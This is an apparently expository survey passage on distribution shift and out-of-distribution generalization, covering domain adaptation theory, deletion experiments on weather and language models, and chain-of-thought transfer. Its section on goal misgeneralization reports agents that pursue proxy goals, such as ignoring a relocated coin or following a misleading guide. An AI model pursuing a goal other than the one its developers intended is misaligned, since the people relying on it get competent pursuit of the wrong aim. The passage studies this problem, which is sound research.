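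Nobody would believe the second rule, but only because of what people already know about medicine. The data don't rule it out, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. The example also shows that covariate shift is a weak assumption when inputs rarely repeat. No X-ray from the first hospital occurs again at the second, so almost any set of diagnoses at the second hospital is compatible with the assumption.

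Collecting more data is only a limited solution. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of cases required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related and even if some classifier in a small class makes no errors in deployment. In some settings, though, most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from deployment, which are often much cheaper, and the labelled sample can stay at its ordinary size.

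These theorems concern the worst labelling rule, which may almost never occur. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) therefore studied the average case in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They assume that the training distribution, the deployment distribution and the labelling rule are drawn together from a known collection of possibilities. The best method then keeps every rule that fits the labelled data, weights each by its probability, and gives each deployment case the label with the most total weight.

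Even this method makes errors when the remaining rules disagree. If rules with 70% of the probability predict that a patient is ill and the rest predict that the patient is well, any method has at least a 30% chance of error on that patient. Dong and colleagues measure the disagreement as an entropy, averaged over deployment cases, and prove that it sets a minimum error for any learner. Unlimited data from the first hospital does not remove this minimum if several rules still fit the data. The result addresses the objection about rare worst cases, but it assumes that the learner knows how likely each possible task is, which nobody knows for real hospitals.

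### The value of a few deployment labels

All of these difficulties come from having no labels from the second hospital. With some labels from that hospital, a developer could ignore the first hospital's data altogether, so theorists ask how many of those labels the first hospital's data can replace.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, answer this with a transfer exponent, ρ. Let a classifier's excess error be its error above the best in its class. The exponent is the smallest ρ for which, up to a constant C,

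(excess error in deployment)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error in training)

Suppose C is 1 and a classifier has an excess error of 1% in training. Its excess error in deployment is at most 1% if ρ is 1, but may be as high as 10% if ρ is 2. The main analysis assumes that the same classifier is best in training and deployment. Under that assumption, if labels are nearly noise-free, the best achievable excess error in deployment is, up to constant factors, the smaller of (V/n_P)^(1/ρ) and V/n_Q, where V is the VC dimension and n_P and n_Q are the numbers of training and deployment labels.

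With V = 10, a million training labels are as useful as a million deployment labels if ρ is 1, about 3,200 if ρ is 2, and about 180 if ρ is 4. By this measure, a large dataset from another hospital can be less useful than an afternoon's labels from the hospital where the model will be used.

Overlap between the two sets of inputs does not determine ρ. In one example, the training inputs lie on a sphere, the deployment inputs lie on a larger sphere, and the classifier is a flat boundary through the centre. No deployment input occurs in training, so importance weights are undefined, yet ρ is 1 and transfer is as good as it can be. Restricting the classifier to flat boundaries makes this possible without overlap. Transfer can also be easier in one direction than the other. If training cases are sparse near the boundary between ill and well, they provide little information about where it lies.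 If they cluster there, a model can learn the boundary faster from them than from deployment data.

Combining the two datasets can work much better than using either alone, although the formula suggests little gain because it takes the better of the two. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) call this strong transfer in *Help Me Help You*, and show that it occurs when several classifiers do well in training but only some of them do well in deployment. For example, the model that relied on a portable scanner's mark was right 90% of the time at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Suppose another model relies on the lungs and is right 90% of the time at both. By the bound for a finite list of candidates, about 55 labelled images from the second hospital are enough to tell the two models apart with 95% confidence. The large training set can then be used to refine the selected model.

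Strong transfer never occurs when the loss and the class of models are both convex, as in ordinary linear regression. In that case, the best guarantee with two datasets is the one a developer would get by using only the better dataset.

Common procedures do not reliably achieve even that. Pooling the two datasets, or choosing between two finished models by testing them on deployment labels, can be worse than using one dataset. Outside the strong regime, procedures like fine-tuning on Q work well if the two distributions share a best predictor, but can cause negative transfer if they don't. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a method can achieve the best rate in every regime, even when the regime is unknown. The method keeps a set of classifiers that remain plausible given both datasets, but so far it is mostly a theoretical construction.

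An older compromise is to minimise a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on deployment labels. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this weighted error differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example with children, this bound is 19 points for α = 0 and 3.8 points for α = 0.8. A larger α lowers the bound but relies more on the small deployment sample, so the best α depends on how many labels there are. In their experiments classifying product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of α did better than training on either source alone or weighting every example equally.

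Stronger assumptions allow faster learning. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, assume that the ideal deployment model is exactly the ideal training model with one transformation applied to its input and another to its output. If the inputs have ten dimensions, the target function is differentiable once and the input densities are differentiable twice, ten times as many deployment cases cut the limit on error by 39% with transfer and by 17% without it. But learning from scratch has the better guarantee if the target function is smooth enough.

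### How many hospitals to train on

A developer who cannot get labels from a new hospital can train on several others and hope that the model learns what they have in common. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the hospitals as a random sample. They assume that some classifier in a given class performs acceptably at every hospital, and ask how many hospitals a developer must sample to find one that performs acceptably at nearly all the rest.

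The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for a chosen error limit and margin, say 30% and 5 percentage points. A group of hospitals is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier has an error below 25% at all the hospitals on one side and above 30% at all those on the other. The dimension D is the size of the largest shattered group. If D is large, good results at some hospitals are weak evidence of good results at the others.

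With n training hospitals, the share of new hospitals where the chosen classifier exceeds the limit is at most of order D(log n)²/n. No method can do much better in general, because there is a nearly matching lower bound of order D/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, D = 5 and a target of 10% would require about 50 hospitals. D is at most of order V log(1/margin), so any class that is learnable at one hospital is also learnable across hospitals. D can be much smaller than this bound, and it is 1 if all the hospitals are sufficiently alike.

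Extra images from the same hospitals do not increase n, the number of hospitals, and most medical datasets come from very few hospitals. Even if a classifier was fixed in advance and did well at three randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 63% of the others, at 95% confidence.

The training method matters too. Suppose one classifier has a 30% error at every hospital, while another has no errors at half the hospitals and a 50% error at the other half. Ordinary training on the pooled data selects the second, because its average error is 25%. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across the training hospitals, which here is the first. Their guarantee covers new hospitals drawn from the same population as the training hospitals, so it does not extend to a children's clinic if the sample was drawn from general hospitals.

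### When causal knowledge helps

Knowledge of what causes what may show which relations will hold on a new distribution. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. The first symptom's relation to cancer changes with skin tone, and nobody knows whether the second's does. A model that uses only the causes is safe but may predict weakly. Adding the second symptom improves the model if that symptom's relation to cancer is stable, but may make it worse if it isn't.

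A few labels from the new population can be enough to choose the best candidate, but only if the candidates differ enough. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the best candidate's deployment error must differ from the others' by an amount of order log(k)/n_Q, where k is the number of candidates and n_Q the number of deployment labels. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list of candidates, even with unlimited training data. If the gap is large enough, there is enough training data and the inputs shift only to a limited extent, the number of deployment labels needed can fall from order m/ε to order m, where m is the number of features and ε the excess error allowed. For 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is a fall from thousands of labels to tens.

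Large changes in the causal mechanisms create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the populations differ a lot. The size of the gap needed also depends on the selection method. With 100 deployment labels, the method of Kostin and colleagues needs a gap of order 0.01, while plain cross-validation may need one of order 0.1.

A relation can stay the same between training and deployment even if the inputs it applies to change. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a toy problem with three digits, X₁, X₂ and X₃. In training, the label is X₁ − X₂, modulo 10, with some random errors. In deployment, it is X₃ − X₂. No set of inputs has the same relation to the label in both training and deployment, so a search for invariant features finds nothing. But a developer who knows that both operations are subtractions can learn subtraction from the training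 data and apply it to the new pair without any deployment labels. If the operation had changed, the training data would not help, and the error would fall only as fast as deployment labels became available.

### How networks behave far from their data

The theorems so far treat a network as one member of a class. Other work examines what a trained network does with an input far outside its training range. Most networks use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. If the input to a network with one layer of these units moves away from the origin in a straight line, each unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, every unit either outputs zero or grows linearly, so the network's output is a straight line.

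Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of very wide networks of this kind quickly approaches a straight line, and they saw the same in experiments with ordinary networks just outside the training range. A network that learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1, and then continues with the slope of 2 it has at x = 1, predicts 19 at x = 10. The right answer is 100, and more data between −1 and 1 would not change the prediction.

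The same paper also shows that a network of this type can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction. This explains why some architectures extrapolate better than others. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the shortest distance to the neighbour plus the length of the last road. A network with the minimum built in has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such a network could handle larger maps than those in training, while a network that also had to learn the minimum did much worse.

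When a classifier's score keeps growing along a line, so does its confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a ReLU classifier's stated confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data in almost every direction.

Measurements on realistic inputs often show the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) tested networks on eight datasets with corrupted or otherwise altered inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the proportion of each label in the training set. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals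 inside the network, so the parts of its calculation that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Scaling an image up without limit makes the internal signals stronger, whereas blur or an unfamiliar style tends to make them weaker. The drift towards a constant prediction is an observed tendency with exceptions, and that prediction isn't always cautious. For example, a pneumonia model trained at Mount Sinai would drift towards predicting that hospital's high rate of the disease for every patient, which would be 28 times too high at the NIH.

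### Which assumptions a developer can check

Each guarantee in this section depends on at least one of the assumptions below.

| Assumption | What it supports | How far a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data cover the deployment cases | Importance weighting | Partly, from unlabelled data, for features such as age or scanner that someone thinks to compare |
| The divergence is small | The 2010 bound | From unlabelled data, if the class of classifiers is simple |
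| One classifier does well in both places (small λ) | The 2010 bound | Only with deployment labels |
| The same input implies the same label probabilities | Importance weighting | Only with deployment labels, and only where the two datasets contain comparable cases |
| The label arises by the same causal mechanism | Invariant and modular predictors | Mainly from subject knowledge; deployment labels can rule out some candidates |
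| New hospitals come from the same population as the training hospitals | Training on many hospitals | From how the hospitals were chosen |
| The relation stays linear beyond the data | Extrapolation by ReLU networks | Not from data inside the training range |

Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, but not that the labelling rule has stayed the same. If the aim is only to measure a finished model's error, a modest number of labelled cases from deployment can replace most of these assumptions. With 500 randomly chosen and correctly labelled cases from the second hospital, a developer can estimate the model's error there to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the relation between P and Q. The estimate holds as long as the second hospital's patients, equipment and diagnostic practice stay the same.

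## Experiments that remove part of the training data

A labelled sample from a second hospital can show that a classifier does badly there, but not why. A classifier may miss hernias because its training data contained only 227 of them, or because hernias are hard to see. To find out which explanation is right, researchers take training data whose contents they know, delete one kind of example, retrain the model from scratch and test both versions on the same cases. Nothing else changes, so any difference in their results beyond chance comes from the deletion.

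Two controls make the comparison more convincing. Deleting examples also shrinks the dataset, so researchers should create a third version by removing the same number of other examples at random. They should also train several models on each version, because training starts from random parameters and two runs on the same data give slightly different models.

### Weather forecasts without strong cyclones

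*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to FourCastNet, a neural network for weather forecasting. FourCastNet takes 20 global atmospheric variables and predicts their values six hours later. It then uses each prediction as the next input to extend the forecast to several days. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

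A cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre, and meteorologists grade cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5. Sun and colleagues made five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015:

- Full contains every snapshot of the global weather.
- noTC leaves out every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removes 25% of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5.
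- Rand is as small as noTC and has the same mix of seasons, but keeps all the strong cyclones.
- noWP leaves out only the snapshots with such low pressures in the tropical Western Pacific.
- noNA does the same for the tropical North Atlantic.

Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each training set, 25 in all. Each copy took about a week on four processors, so the experiment used roughly 700 processor-days. They tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these storms Category 5, although the official scale uses wind speed, by which more than 20 storms reached Category 5 in those years. For each storm, they started every copy from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

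Hurricane Lee of 2023 shows the effect most clearly. Its winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Rand models reached Category 5 strength, though about a day late. In every forecast from the noTC models, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster who relied on them would have expected a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong.

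The other storms followed the same pattern. When the noTC forecasts began while a storm was still weak, they predicted some strengthening on the first day, but this slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of the tropical training data. When they began after the storm passed that limit, they predicted weakening, but the real storm intensified. The Full and Rand models also underestimated the strongest storms, but by much less. Because those two performed alike, the smaller dataset cannot explain noTC's failure.

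The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem. The Full, Rand and noTC models had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. noTC also predicted the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well as Full. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The models trained without strong cyclones in one ocean did much better than noTC. Both noWP and noNA predicted that every test storm in the missing basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP was about as good as Full. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input implicitly contains the location and a model could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places. Mid-latitude storms did not help noTC in the same way, even though many of them have pressures as low as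 a Category 5 cyclone. Temperature differences between air masses drive those storms, whereas heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so the training data for noTC included very low pressures but not in tropical cyclones.

Sun and colleagues also looked at a possible physical explanation. In a real cyclone, the inward pressure force nearly balances the outward forces on the circling air. Neither the Full nor the noTC forecasts reproduced this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and noTC was not noticeably worse. Building the balance into the model might therefore do little for unseen storms. Giving rare examples more weight would not help noTC, because its training data contains no strong cyclones.

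The evidence is strong for FourCastNet and cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in the same way, but the team retrained only FourCastNet, which takes less compute to train than its successors. Each deleted snapshot also included the conditions around the cyclone, so the experiment removed slightly more than cyclones and measures the loss of both.

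### Generating storms beyond the record

An October 2026 experiment had a more hopeful result for rainfall. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. It turns random noise, step by step, into an hourly sequence of rainfall maps that continues a storm's first hours. They developed it on ten years of rainfall over southeast Texas.

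To test whether StormGen could extrapolate, researchers excluded from its training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity, and this share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

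For Hurricane Harvey, Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen one hour of rainfall from around landfall and generated 64 continuations. These lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of the real storm. For two watersheds north of central Houston, the median continuation had 268 mm of rain in the next 24 hours, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data, though the real total was within the generated range. StormGen tends to generate longer and wetter storms in general.

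This result is compatible with the cyclone experiment, because generating storms is easier than forecasting one. A forecast has to match a particular storm, so predicting a catastrophe when a moderate storm is coming is an error, whereas a generator produces many possible storms and does well if some of them resemble the real one. StormGen also had help that FourCastNet did not. Tsao and colleagues withheld the excluded storm's duration and intensity, but they set StormGen to produce extreme storms, using a definition of "extreme" taken from the training data. The test therefore can't show whether StormGen would have predicted from Harvey's first hour that the storm would be extreme.

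Some of the excluded storms may also have been new only in their combination of duration and intensity. A storm that was both long and intense can lie beyond the boundary even if the training data contained equally long storms and equally intense ones. An engineer can use such scenarios to test how a drainage system copes with a storm worse than any on record. The scenarios are not enough to estimate how often such a storm will come, since their frequencies and magnitudes first require calibration, according to Tsao and colleagues.

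### A language model without zero

Deleting a concept from a language model's training data is harder than deleting storms, because text refers to the same thing in many ways. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) left out the number zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None had zero as a term or as the answer. The symbol 0 appeared at the end of answers like 10, so the models had practice writing it. They then tested the models on 1,000 sums that involved zero, such as 3 − 3 = 0.

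Some of the models had first learned English from web text. To keep them from also learning arithmetic from it, Zeng and colleagues changed most numerals to words and removed documents containing mathematical symbols, which left 45% of the collection.

None of the models could handle sums with zero without seeing examples of them, whether or not they had learned English. Their accuracy on other sums levelled off at a high value, but their accuracy on sums with zero did not improve. Zeng and colleagues then put some examples with zero back into the training data. With 64 such examples, 0.64% of the total, the model that had learned English got more than 60% of the test right. With 1,024, it got more than 90% right. On average, a model that had learned English needed 48.5% fewer examples with zero to reach the same accuracy as one that had not (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%).

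Language pretraining therefore made the examples more useful, but the models still needed them. The study doesn't establish why pretraining on English helped. The models may have associated zero with words like "nothing", or pretraining may only have given them better general-purpose starting parameters.

Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the digits from one to nine in turn. The models did best on digits in the middle of the range and worst on zero and nine. In a number system with only eight digits, the hardest were zero and seven. One explanation they offer is that a model can place an unseen 4 between 3 and 5, but 0 and 9 have neighbours on only one side. This fits the models' internal representations, in which the middle digits resembled more of the other digits. Nine is also the only digit for which adding one requires carrying.

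Two larger models with a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed without examples. Their pretraining data included ordinary arithmetic, so Zeng and colleagues replaced all the digits with new symbols. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the pretraining data also included text about zero, and the models failed to recognise it under a new symbol.

### Step-by-step reasoning outside the training data

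Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued that these steps mostly reproduce patterns from training, whereas one might expect real reasoning to carry over to new problems.

Researchers trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the training examples showed the result of the first operation before the final answer.

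Models tested by Zhao and colleagues were right 100% of the time on pairs of operations they had seen in training. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. Accuracy was 0.01%, although the models had seen that operation in training. They got the intermediate step right every time, but then continued as in the most similar training pair, which gave the wrong answer.

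In another test, models made the opposite error, writing incorrect steps but reaching the correct answer. They had seen the two operations in only one order and had to apply them in the other. They always wrote the steps for the familiar order, but their answers were always right because the order doesn't affect the result. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the written steps are correct, and the earlier test shows that the answer can be wrong even when the steps are right.

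Changes of length caused similar failures. After training on strings of four letters, the models failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Small changes to the wording of the question also lowered accuracy. Inserting an extra symbol lowered it the most, and changes to the letters or the operations lowered it more than changes to the rest of the instructions.

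The models recovered quickly once they saw a few of the missing cases. Further training with a small proportion of unseen data, about 0.015%, was enough for them to learn a new pair of operations. Zhao and colleagues found the same patterns in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

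From this they conclude that the difference between training and test data governs whether chain-of-thought reasoning works. Their theorem supports this less than it seems to. Like the 2010 bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it limits the test error to the training error plus a term for the difference between the two distributions. When the two sets of problems have nothing in common, that term is so large that the bound doesn't rule out any result. Only experiments can show whether a model fails on a new combination, and later experiments have had different results.

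### Training examples that let reasoning extend

Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate worked examples. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer.

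The theorem concerns a simple network trained on a puzzle. The input lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points, along with a starting point on one of them. The network must name the last point of that chain. The efficient method is to follow the links one at a time. At the start of training, the network is slightly more likely to move forwards, but it sometimes moves backwards or jumps to the other chain.

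If enough of the training puzzles start within a few steps of the end, the network learns to follow the links from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. The training time grows only with the square of n. But if every training puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network barely changes, even after training for a time exponential in n.

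Long puzzles give almost no useful feedback to an unskilled network. If it has a 10% chance of jumping between the two chains at each step, it gets through three steps without a jump 73% of the time, but through 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. After a jump, either chain is equally likely to supply the final answer, so the reward is close to a coin toss and doesn't reflect whether most of the steps were good.

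Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same effect in the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on systems of equations, graded by how much reasoning each required, and tested it on grade 15. The model reached 52.9% accuracy when trained only on grade 15, and 96.2% when trained on an even mixture of grades 1 to 15. It reached 91.6% with a mixture of grades 1 to 10, although that mixture contained nothing as hard as the test. Training only on very easy examples was not enough for the model to do well on the test.

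A model whose training distribution matched the test exactly did far worse than one trained on no examples at the test's level of difficulty. The error bounds for matching distributions still hold, but they guarantee only that training accuracy will predict test accuracy, not that training will find a good model. The theorem covers a single-layer network on one puzzle, and the experiments cover one type of mathematical problem, so the right mixture for other tasks still has to be found by experiment.

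Liang, Yuan and Zhou (November 2026) ran experiments closer to those of Zhao and colleagues. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on strings made from six symbols. They used five operations, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates, and tested the model on chains of up to nine.

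| Training chains | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 operations | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

After training on chains of three operations, the model solved 79% of chains of nine when it wrote out its steps and 5% when it did not. It could also use an operation in combinations it had not seen in training. When Liang and colleagues kept string reversal only in the one-step training examples, accuracy on chains of nine was 87%. Accuracy was lowest, at 67%, when the operation restricted this way was duplication.

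The format of the written steps helps to explain this. After each step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations. After six of nine operations, this record looked like the start of a three-operation problem, which the model had seen in training. When Liang and colleagues removed the record, average accuracy on chains of seven fell from 85% to 68%, while accuracy on chains of three hardly changed.

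They also prove that the expected loss on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the expected losses on its steps. The constant depends on how much text each step contains, not on the number of steps. The bound is useful only if the model is accurate on the kinds of step in the long problem. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model did not meet this condition on the missing pair, because no training example had shown the first letter moving to the end a second time.

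The success is still partial, with 79% accuracy on chains of nine. If errors were independent and each step had been as reliable as in a chain of three, accuracy would have been 98%. The individual steps must therefore have become less reliable, perhaps because the model had never seen such a long list of remaining operations.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once. Liang and colleagues used more operations, more varied combinations and a fuller record of each step. They also started from a pretrained model, but this is unlikely to fully explain the different results, since Zhao and colleagues saw failures in larger pretrained models too. The 2025 results show that reasoning in written steps can be brittle after narrow training, but they don't support the broader claim that it can't go beyond its training distribution.

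### Learning a goal that only fits the training levels

A model can also learn a skill that carries over to new conditions but use it for the wrong purpose. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right.

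Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but in training "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same reward, so nothing in the data favoured getting the coin. This is an extreme case of correlation shift in which the coin's position was the misleading cue.

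In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one rewarded in training. To distinguish this from incompetence, researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it was pursuing some goal and one in which it was following fixed habits without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

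Restoring a few of the missing examples also helped here. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often, and higher percentages increased this further. In a maze, by contrast, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location even when the cheese was placed at different points in a moderately large area around that corner.

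The agent that had learned to go to the end of the level could have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But a second part of the same system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

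Counting coins can make such an agent look better than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the small difference came from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

Some new situations have no correct answer until someone specifies one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", so the agent would need further examples or a built-in preference to identify the intended goal.

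*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, was given a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, but all ten examples also fitted the rule of asking at least one question first.

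In another of their cases, the training data lacked situations that arise late in an episode. An agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could collect shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. When tested for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples.

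Shah and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. They tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. Random movement would usually have scored about zero. Their definition of pursuing a wrong goal concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

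A possible remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which a rare level with a misplaced coin barely affects. Regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets, is large in those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under training that approximately maximises average reward, but not under training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires. The approach also needs a generator that can produce the unusual levels.

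### From small models to frontier systems

Nobody has published a comparable deletion experiment on the full training data of a frontier system, and the cost makes one unlikely. Researchers can instead teach an existing model an invented task and leave out some of that task's examples, as Liang and colleagues did.

This method controls only the data added after pretraining. The pretraining data may have included similar examples, in which case success is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears. Failure is also ambiguous, as with the billion-parameter models that had already learned about zero.

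A small network that learns to follow chains longer than any in its training data shows that networks of its type can do so. When a small network fails, a larger one may still succeed, because it has more capacity and its broader training data are more likely to contain something similar to whatever is missing. FourCastNet could forecast strong Atlantic cyclones after training on strong cyclones only from the Pacific, and a model trained on much of the web has seen many more such related examples. Zeng and colleagues present the missing zero as a warning about mathematical discovery, but they also mention that AI systems have helped to solve an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their experiment can't be used to predict how far such systems will get.

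The numbers in these studies apply even less widely. Sixty-four examples of zero and 2% of CoinRun levels were enough to greatly improve particular models on particular tasks, but a frontier system might need more or fewer. The explanations apply more widely. If two rules fit all the training examples equally well, a larger model can't learn from those examples which rule its developers meant, although its pretraining may favour the sensible one.

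## Tests of transfer between similar tasks

Developers often have plenty of data for one task and want to use a model trained on it for a similar task. A robot that can put a bowl on a stove may have to do so in a different kitchen, and a model that writes good Python may have to use a language that is rare in its training data. Tests of transfer measure how much of the skill carries over.

### Measuring transfer

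The gain over training from scratch is the difference in performance between a model that has already learned something else and one that starts from random parameters, when both get the same examples of the target task and the same amount of training on it. Another measure is how many fewer target examples the pretrained model needs to reach a given level of performance. The 48.5% saving that Zeng and colleagues found for sums with zero is an example of this second measure.

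Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found a formula for the saving in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on D_F characters of Python. They then worked out how many extra characters of Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, the saving was close to

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

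where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a saving of about 140 million characters, more than 400 times the Python it had. Ten times as much Python raises the saving by only about half, so pretraining matters most when target data is scarce. The source matters too. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, the saving for this model was nearly four times larger.

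In *Dynin-Robotics*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining on recordings of robots greatly improved a robot policy, a program that chooses a robot's next movement. They started with two copies of a model pretrained on text, images and speech, and trained one of them further on about 1.33 million robot recordings from 48 datasets. Both copies then had 70,000 steps of training on two simulated tasks, picking out a fruit and inserting a flower. The copy with robot pretraining succeeded in 49.6% of trials, and the copy without it in 3.3%. The weaker copy might have caught up if given more steps, so the size of the gain depends on the training budget.

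Many studies have no such control and report only how far performance falls when the task changes. The fall shows whether a model is fit for the new task, but not whether training on the old task helped, because the new task may simply be harder.

### How transfer can make a model worse

Negative transfer can arise even in a very simple problem. Suppose a disease affects 30% of patients at one hospital and 40% at a second. A model that uses the first hospital's rate at the second is off by 10 percentage points, however much data the first hospital has. An estimate from n patients at the second hospital has a typical error of √(0.24/n), which is 22 points for 5 patients and 5 points for 100. Using the first hospital's rate therefore helps if the second hospital has data on fewer than 24 patients, and hurts if it has more.

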